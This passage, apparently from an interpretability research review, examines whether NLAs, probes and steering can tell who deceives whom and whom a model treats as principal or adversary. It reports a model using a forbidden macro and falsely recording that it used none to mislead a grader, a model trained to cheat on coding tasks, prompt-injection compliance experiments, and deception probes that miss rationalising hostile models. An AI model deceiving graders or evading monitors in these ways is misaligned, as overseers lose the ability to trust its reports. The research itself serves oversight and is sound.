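The same paper introduces a tool that can express a relation directly. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the *reconstructor* tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. If z is the description that the verbalizer writes for activation h, and R(z) is the reconstruction, training reduces the error

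‖h − R(z)‖²

Both parts first train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model might be thinking at some point in a text. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

NLA descriptions can name both the agent and the patient. In the blackmail scenario, one description for Opus 4.6 reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which makes the model the target of the manipulation. In a training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which makes the model the deceiver and the grader the victim. A list containing "trick" and "grader" would leave the reader to infer those roles.

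NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This is evidence that NLAs recovered one binding, between the user and a language. In a broader check on five transcripts, however, the researchers counted only how often the descriptions mentioned each language. They didn't measure whether the descriptions attributed the language to the right person, so the count can't show whether NLAs recovered the binding in those transcripts.

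The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names and other details. Who did what to whom is such a detail, so a description that correctly identified deception as the theme but swapped the deceiver and the victim would fit this pattern of errors.

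*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a small independent experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, found that about 90 percent of the NLA's specific claims, such as names and numbers, had no support in the text. In the post's example, the NLA's description says "James is alive" when the text says this of Mike. That NLA explained only 41 percent of the variance, and the rate of unsupported claims may be lower for Anthropic's. Rewarding the verbalizer for using names and numbers that appear in the text raised the share it got right from 12 to 42 percent. But this reward would score "the model deceived the user" and "the user deceived the model" equally, because both use the same words.

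A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which some NLAs started from plausible summaries and others from implausible ones. The second group reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. An NLA's two parts can evidently share a code whose literal meaning is wrong.

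Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true, and they recommend checking important ones with other methods. They did this in a case where Opus 4.6 received 492 from a rigged calculator but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis of the model's features suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

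#### Asking an activation a question

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. An auditor could then ask who is deceiving whom. But if the question mentions deception, the model can make up a plausible deceiver without finding one in the activation. The question-answering models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained confidently invented explanations, and rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent. These models were trained on one narrow dataset, so better training might help.

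None of these studies tests whether the sentence-writing tools identify agents and patients correctly. Dawlah and colleagues propose trying an NLA on Gemma-3-27B as future work. Their four-sentence design would suit this test well, because an auditor could check whether the NLA's description of "the doctor was treated by the lawyer" assigned the roles correctly.

Another test would be to exchange the deceiver and the victim in a description and see whether the reconstructor's output gets worse. If it didn't, training would have put little pressure on the verbalizer to get the roles right. Small edits to a description can change the reconstruction enough to affect a model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. When they steered Opus 4.6 with the resulting change in the reconstruction, the model chose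 odd numbers more often. But that edit replaced a concept, whereas exchanging two roles would keep the same concepts.

### Whose deception a detector detects

A probe for deception takes less compute to run than an NLA, which generates about 500 tokens for every activation. But if the model is the deceiver in every deceptive training example, the probe may learn to detect only the topic of deception. It could then respond just as strongly when a user is lying to the model or when the model is summarising a fraud trial.

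Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that a model uses the same directions for an emotion whether the user, a character or the assistant has it. If deception works the same way, a probe along the direction for deception would detect it without showing who was being deceptive.

A good test would compare similarly worded transcripts in which the model deceives the user, the user deceives the model, or the model describes a deception between other people. None of these studies runs that test on a deception probe. The nearest evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" on 40 ordinary coding prompts. The words appeared often in that model but almost never in a version without that training. Nobody in the prompts was deceiving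 anyone, so the words can't have referred to somebody else's deception. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the lens can tell deceivers apart.

The count was highest when the researchers made the response begin with "I". They suggest this may mean that the disposition is bound to the model's identity. One could check this by having the model quote a dishonest character whose words also begin with "I".

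Another of their experiments did compare the model with somebody else. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5's answer begin with an option the model had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when the answer instead had a campaigner against high living costs choose higher food prices. "BUT" therefore distinguished the model's own preferences from another person's, although other words of conflict, such as "false" and "although", appeared in both cases. The comparison is also confounded, because the campaigner's choice is an obvious mistake, whereas the model's preferences concerned questions with no agreed answer.

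NLAs have failed to distinguish a conversation's topic from the model's own situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect when Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, and checked 50 ordinary coding transcripts for false alarms. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. A deception detector with the same weakness would raise false alarms when a model helped someone investigate a fraud or write a crime novel.

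## Reading whom a model takes to be its principal or its adversary

Even if a detector correctly identified the deceiver in a conversation, an auditor would still need to know that party's standing with the model, that is, whether the model obeys them, ignores them or works against them. Researchers can now measure some parts of this fairly well, but others hardly at all.

### Four things an auditor might want to know

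Suppose a user pastes a supplier's email into a message to a company's AI assistant. The email tells the assistant to change the supplier's bank details in the company's records. An auditor could ask four questions about this case.

| Question | What the answer should be |
|---|---|
| Which speaker role labels the text? | User |
| What source does the model take the text to have? | The supplier |
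| Whose instructions does the model treat as authoritative? | The user's, but not the supplier's |
| Whom does the model take to be hostile? | Possibly the supplier, or someone impersonating the supplier |

The transcript shows only the label, and the other answers can vary independently. A model could represent the supplier as the email's author and still follow the email's instructions, or it could decline to follow them without representing anyone as an adversary.

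*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company intends Claude to treat parties other than its principals. These non-principals include the person on the other side of a conversation that Claude is translating, a rival's AI agent in a negotiation, and inputs such as documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should treat any instructions in these inputs as information. It should therefore notice that the supplier's email contains an instruction, then act on what the user wants.

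Under this scheme, whether a party is a principal depends on whom it is dealing with. When one instance of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so its instructions have authority over them, while anything they send back counts only as information. A tool that found the concept "principal" active in such an exchange wouldn't show which instance had authority over which.

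An auditor also has to read authority and hostility separately. Most non-principals are harmless, and Anthropic wants Claude to be considerate towards them, becoming suspicious of another agent only if it is clearly acting with ill intent. An operator who clearly has malicious intentions is still a principal, but should get less cooperation.

A model's behaviour doesn't always show how much authority it gives the source of an instruction. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it would trust a user. But if the text asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do that for a user anyway. Compliance shows whose authority a model accepts only when the model wouldn't follow the instruction for just anyone.

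### Measuring the perceived source

Ye and colleagues built *role probes*, which measure where a model takes a text to come from. For each model, they trained the probes on 1,250 sequences of web text. They put the same text under all five speaker labels so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. For every token, a probe gives a probability for each speaker role.

The table shows the average probability of "reasoning" that the probe gave to the model's reasoning in a gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening.

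| Labels on the conversation | Score for "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

With correct labels, the probe scored the user's text 3 percent as reasoning and the assistant's answers 5 percent, so it separated the speaker roles well in a kind of text it wasn't trained on. The result without labels is more surprising, because a probe that had learned only the effect of labels should have had nothing to detect. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

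The same thing happened with user text in four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers relabelled the user's text in 200 real conversations as tool output, but it still scored 76 to 88 percent as user text and never more than 20 percent as tool output.

These scores show that style moves the activations along the directions the probe reads. Showing that the model has no other record of the true label is harder, because the training text had no strong style and so nothing pushed the probe to avoid directions that also respond to style. Training a second probe on every combination of style and label could reveal a separate record. If one existed, an auditor could compare the two probes' outputs and flag text whose label and perceived source disagreed.

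A token's score for "system" also fell with its distance from the start of the text, and inserting system labels made no difference. This fits an earlier result in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), where models fine-tuned to distinguish system text from user text often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning. More varied training data helped only partly and tended to fix one shortcut at a time. Changing the position numbers that the model receives with each token helped it learn clearer distinctions. A model that keeps speaker roles apart in testing may therefore fail when system text appears late or contains an unusual task, so an auditor should vary both the position and the task.

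### Whether the perceived source affects compliance

Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 prompt injections on an AI agent and measured how strongly the hidden command registered as user text. They kept the command's wording the same and varied only its presentation. The agent followed the command 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest. They took the measurement before the agent had written anything, so a monitor could in principle use it as a warning.

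The correlation doesn't establish that the perceived source causes the compliance. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and got results in the same direction. But when Mogford steered the model along the probe's "reasoning" direction, the probe's score changed as expected while compliance hardly changed.

Mogford withdrew the conclusion that the probe reads a by-product after a positive control also failed. The control pushed the model along a direction calculated from the difference between cases where it had complied and cases where it had refused, which ought to have changed compliance if anything could. Pushing towards compliance slightly lowered the rate, from 25 to 19 percent. Since the method couldn't change behaviour as intended even along this direction, its failure along the probe's direction was only weak evidence that the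 probe reads a by-product.

Patching had the opposite problem. Mogford copied in activations from a version of the text reworded to sound less like reasoning, and compliance fell from 75 to 25 percent. A random change of the same size to the activations reduced compliance just as much.

Two other observations made Mogford doubt that the probe measures what causes compliance. About 95 percent of the difference between the original and reworded activations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe's score didn't predict compliance among texts of the same style. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever accurately but can't cure it.

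Charles Ye (charlescye) agreed in a reply that the probe measures the model's representation of the source but isn't the direction that controls it. Early steering results from Ye's team were promising but didn't prove robust. Ye defended a different claim, that mistaking the source causes compliance, with a method economists call instrumental variables. If researchers can't change a suspected cause directly, they can change something else that affects it and watch the outcome. Here, changing how a command is presented changes its user score, and compliance changes with the score. The score comes first, so compliance can't have caused it. Ye argued that any hidden common cause would have to respond to real labels and to the presentation but to nothing in the command itself, so it would amount to the perceived source.

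This argument holds only if the presentation affects compliance solely through the perceived source. A presentation could also make a command more prominent, which might itself increase compliance. In the paper, higher user scores went with more compliance even among presentations that all attributed the command to the user, which partly addresses this concern. But prominence could vary among those presentations too.

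A steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b in August 2026 gave more direct evidence. The experimenters took the average activation of a command when it was presented as the user's and subtracted the average when it was presented as a tool's. Adding this difference to commands presented as a tool's raised the share that the agent followed from almost none to nearly 80 percent. Subtracting it from commands presented as the user's reduced compliance to almost zero. The experimenters kept the text the same throughout, ran 50 trials at each steering strength, and compared the additions with random vectors.

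This result is compatible with Mogford's. The August experiment distinguished users from tools, whereas Mogford studied text that sounds like reasoning, and its direction came from averaged activations instead of a probe's weights. Together, the results suggest that a model's representation of the source influences whose commands it follows, although steering along a probe's direction may not reveal this.

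However, the difference between the two presentations could include "I should obey this" as well as "the user wrote this". The experiment can't separate perceived source from authority, because for an ordinary user the two go together. A useful control would present the command as one the user wrote but later withdrew, so that the user was still the source but the command no longer had authority.

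### Whose instructions the model follows

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies authority more directly, using cases in which the system text and the user give conflicting instructions. Probes trained on the last token of the prompt predicted which the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on the two outcomes) of 95.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 93.0 percent for gpt-oss-20b. According to the paper, a high score is to be expected, because a model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. The probes' margin over a baseline that used only descriptive data about each prompt, 20 and 16 percentage points respectively, is more informative.

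An auditor could use such a probe to predict, just before a model acts, whose instruction it will follow. But that choice doesn't show whom the model takes to be its principal. The model might follow the user in one case because it accepts the user's authority, and in another because the user's instruction is easier to carry out. The two sides also have different labels, so the probe never has to link authority to a particular person. It might not help tell a thief from an honest colleague when both type under the user label.

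Models also defer to people about facts, which may have little to do with obedience. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) added wrong hints to medical questions and attributed them to people of different rank. When a hint from a board-certified physician changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the accuracy of probes for the correct answer fell below chance. Hints from junior doctors and students disrupted the correct answer less. The model evidently responds to rank, but believing a physician about a diagnosis is different from following the physician's orders. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for deferring to a cited source and for agreeing with the user, and concludes that the two aren't interchangeable. An auditor who finds an "authority" direction therefore has to check what kind of authority it represents.

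### What a model infers about its user

Hryszko (March 2026) reported in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* that no published work had looked specifically for a representation that separates adversarial from benign interlocutors. Hryszko expected one to exist because developers reward models for pleasing users and also train them to resist users who disguise harmful requests. If it does exist, Hryszko argued, a linear probe should separate the two kinds of user, and its output should correlate with whether the model complies or resists. Hryszko also predicted that this representation would be distinct from the "Assistant Axis", a direction that other researchers had found to track how far a model has moved from its usual persona.

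*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that reads and edits what a model infers about its user, including whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. The paper applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

The method begins by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 58,000 conversations. The questions cover 13 attributes, such as education, income, style of interaction and intent. The model's answers are the training target, so the tool learns what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong.

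Next, a matrix A compresses the activation h at the end of the conversation into a vector of 128 numbers:

v = A h

A second copy of the model sees a question about the user but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, writes the compressed vector into this copy's activation h_s:

h_s′ = h_s + B v

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy gets all its information about the user through v, so v must contain that information in a form the model can use.

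Probes on v identified the 13 attributes nearly as well as probes on the full activation, which is 32 times as long. Editing v was also much more effective than editing the full activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing v changed the model's answer about an attribute to the intended one 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for steering the full activation and 13 percent for a random vector. But the edits to v also changed answers about the other attributes 37 percent of the time.

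#### Intent and refusal

The experiments most relevant to safety involve refusal. Holmov and colleagues placed 390 prompts along the direction from adversarial to benign intent in Llama-3.1-8B. Position along this direction predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether the model would refuse. When they moved the inferred intent towards benign while keeping a set of harmful requests the same, refusals fell from 98 to 62 percent. Random changes of the same size and changes to the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects.

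This confirms Hryszko's prediction that a readable representation of intent correlates with compliance or resistance. The main experiments don't compare that representation with the Assistant Axis, so that part of the prediction remains open.

The experiment holds the text of the request constant but not the model's assessment of the request. A push towards "benign user" might also make the request seem less harmful to the model, or might partly coincide with the general refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Changing the user's gender doesn't test for either possibility. One could check by asking the model, after the edit, how harmful the request would be if it came from someone else. If only the assessment of the user had changed, the answer should stay the same.

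The direction is also less specific than its name suggests. The directions for intent, hostile style, scepticism towards AI and intolerance of errors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. An auditor using this direction to find fraudsters might be unable to tell a polite one from an angry but honest customer.

A reading of "benign" may mean little. Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector as a benign user with 98 percent confidence. The model apparently assumes good intent until something suggests otherwise, so the reading could reflect either trust the user has earned or a lack of evidence.

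Training examples also need to be chosen carefully. Probes trained on prompts that stated the user's attributes explicitly scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A probe trained on users who say they are attackers would probably miss attackers who don't say so.

An auditor also has to know where to read. Holmov and colleagues read a single layer at the end of the conversation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had models fill in an imaginary Wikipedia fact box about users who had mentioned something about themselves, and traced how the models inferred the facts. It found that the inferences weren't stored at a fixed token position, which fits evidence that slots in Qwen3-32B shift with the current speaker. The fact-box method also assumes that there is one user to describe, and would need changes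 before it could be used to identify which of two people in a conversation the model distrusts.

### Hostile people and harmful requests

Several recent probes for "user intent" classify requests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains its probes on 29 datasets, with coding, customer support and creative writing on the benign side and scams, unsafe requests and attacks on the malicious side. It reports that ordinary typos can make them fail. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes for malicious inputs on 13 benchmarks held out from training. Both sets of probes are useful for filtering prompts, but every malicious example differs from the benign ones in what it asks for, so a probe can succeed without representing anything about the person asking.

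*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how much probes for harmful requests can depend on wording. On one independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset also didn't carry over to another. If an auditor used such a probe to decide whom the model treats as an adversary, it could easily misclassify a novelist writing about poison.

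Hostility toward the assistant and harmful requests often occur separately in real conversations. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,000 English chatbot conversations, comparing a detector for insults, threats and coercion aimed at the assistant with a moderation system that mostly flagged requests for toxic content. The two systems' flags overlapped only weakly. After correcting for the detectors' mistakes, they estimate that 0.9 percent of user turns mistreated the assistant. At that rate, if a detector had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

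Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to tell how much of a probe's success comes from wording. The *floor* is the score one can get from simple features of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible from the whole input. The useful measure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a statistical task where Garg could calculate both the floor and the ceiling for a probe's score, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered nearly the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling as before. The lower score alone was therefore not evidence that the model had got worse at the task. Garg also applied a floor based only on the input text to four well-known probing studies, on geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and users' demographics.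 Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe's accuracy therefore can't establish that a model represents its user unless it is compared with what the wording alone predicts.

Wording could also account for part of the refusal result, since the name of an explosive in a request may predict both the inferred intent and the refusal. Holmov and colleagues' edit is stronger evidence than their prediction, because wording can't explain why refusals fell after the edit.

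### The model and the character it plays

A model can also play a character who has enemies. If a user asks it to play a spy who distrusts everyone, an auditor who finds signs of suspicion needs to know whether they reflect the spy's attitude or the model's own assessment of the user.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied a related question about facts in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play 15 historical figures, such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score false claims. Some were claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Others were claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

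Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it barely changed the model's representation of what was true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. More thorough character training, which teaches a written description of the character's outlook, raised it by 0.12. The largest rise was 0.28, in a model with *emergent misalignment* (broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad behaviour), for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

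The character did affect the scores: under every method, false claims the character would have believed scored as less false than other false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

These results suggest that a model playing a suspicious spy may keep its own view of the user separate from the spy's. But Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test beliefs about who is a friend or an enemy, and these may work differently. A model learns about the ether in training, before it plays Darwin. It learns who its user is only during the conversation, so it may have no firm view of its own to keep separate.

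Detecting a model's own hostile intent is no substitute for reading whom it considers an adversary. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that behave with equal hostility, one that is deceptive and one that rationalises its hostility. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the deceptive version 96 percent of the time and the rationalising version 21 percent of the time, less often than it flagged an honest model (33 percent). Such a probe might miss a model that considered its developer an adversary and felt justified in opposing it.

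### A test that would count

Ye and colleagues vary only the label on a fixed text, and Holmov and colleagues change behaviour by altering the model's representation of a single user. A convincing test of whether a tool can read whom a model takes to be its principal or its adversary would combine both methods in a conversation with several parties.

Suppose that Dana sets up an account and asks the assistant to help sell a boat. Priya later gets in with a stolen password. The conversation then contains two instructions, both under the user label:

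- Dana asks the assistant to file the latest offer under "open".
- Priya asks it to file the same offer under "closed".

The matching conversation swaps the names in the opening events, so Priya owns the account and Dana stole the password, but keeps the instructions the same. Both conversations contain the same words, and neither contains "principal", "adversary" or a synonym. A model that follows the account's owner should choose "open" in one conversation and "closed" in the other. Both instructions are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse either for its content.

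Half the conversations should mention the theft before the account's creation, since a tool might otherwise pick up the order of mention instead of the roles. Half should make the thief more courteous than the owner, so that rudeness doesn't identify the adversary. The conversations should also include a bystander, Sam. Otherwise, a tool that could identify only the principal would get the adversary right by elimination. Including Sam gives six ways to assign principal, adversary and bystander, and such a tool would have to guess between two of them.

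A simple word count couldn't solve this task, so Garg's floor would be at chance for that kind of input. But a classifier could still do well by using which name appears next to "stolen password". The test therefore needs new events, such as a forged letter or a former employee who kept a key, as well as new names. New names matter because a linear probe can learn separate facts about Dana and Priya that don't apply to Tomás.

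The auditor also needs independent evidence of how the model understood the situation. The file it chooses shows whose instructions it accepts, but not whom it considers hostile, since it should ignore Sam's instructions as well as Priya's. The test could also let the model warn the owner about somebody. A warning about Priya but not Sam would indicate that the model regards Priya as a threat. This evidence matters most when the model is wrong. If a courteous thief persuades it to choose "closed", the correct reading is that the model takes Priya to be its principal. Such cases may be scarce. If a model made this mistake 2 percent of the time, 10,000 conversations would yield about 200.

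Finally, the experimenter intervenes by copying the activations that supposedly record standing from one conversation into its partner. The model should switch from "open" to "closed" but still correctly identify who spoke first and what each person asked for. Otherwise, the edit may have swapped the two people completely. A random change of the same size shouldn't produce the switch, a check that Mogford's patching failed. Copying all the activations from the opening events should produce it. If it doesn't, the method is too weak for a negative result to be informative.

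If the model's choice changed but the tool's reading didn't, the tool would be reading a record that the model doesn't use for this decision. If the reading changed but the model still chose "open", the experimenter might have edited only a copy of the binding.
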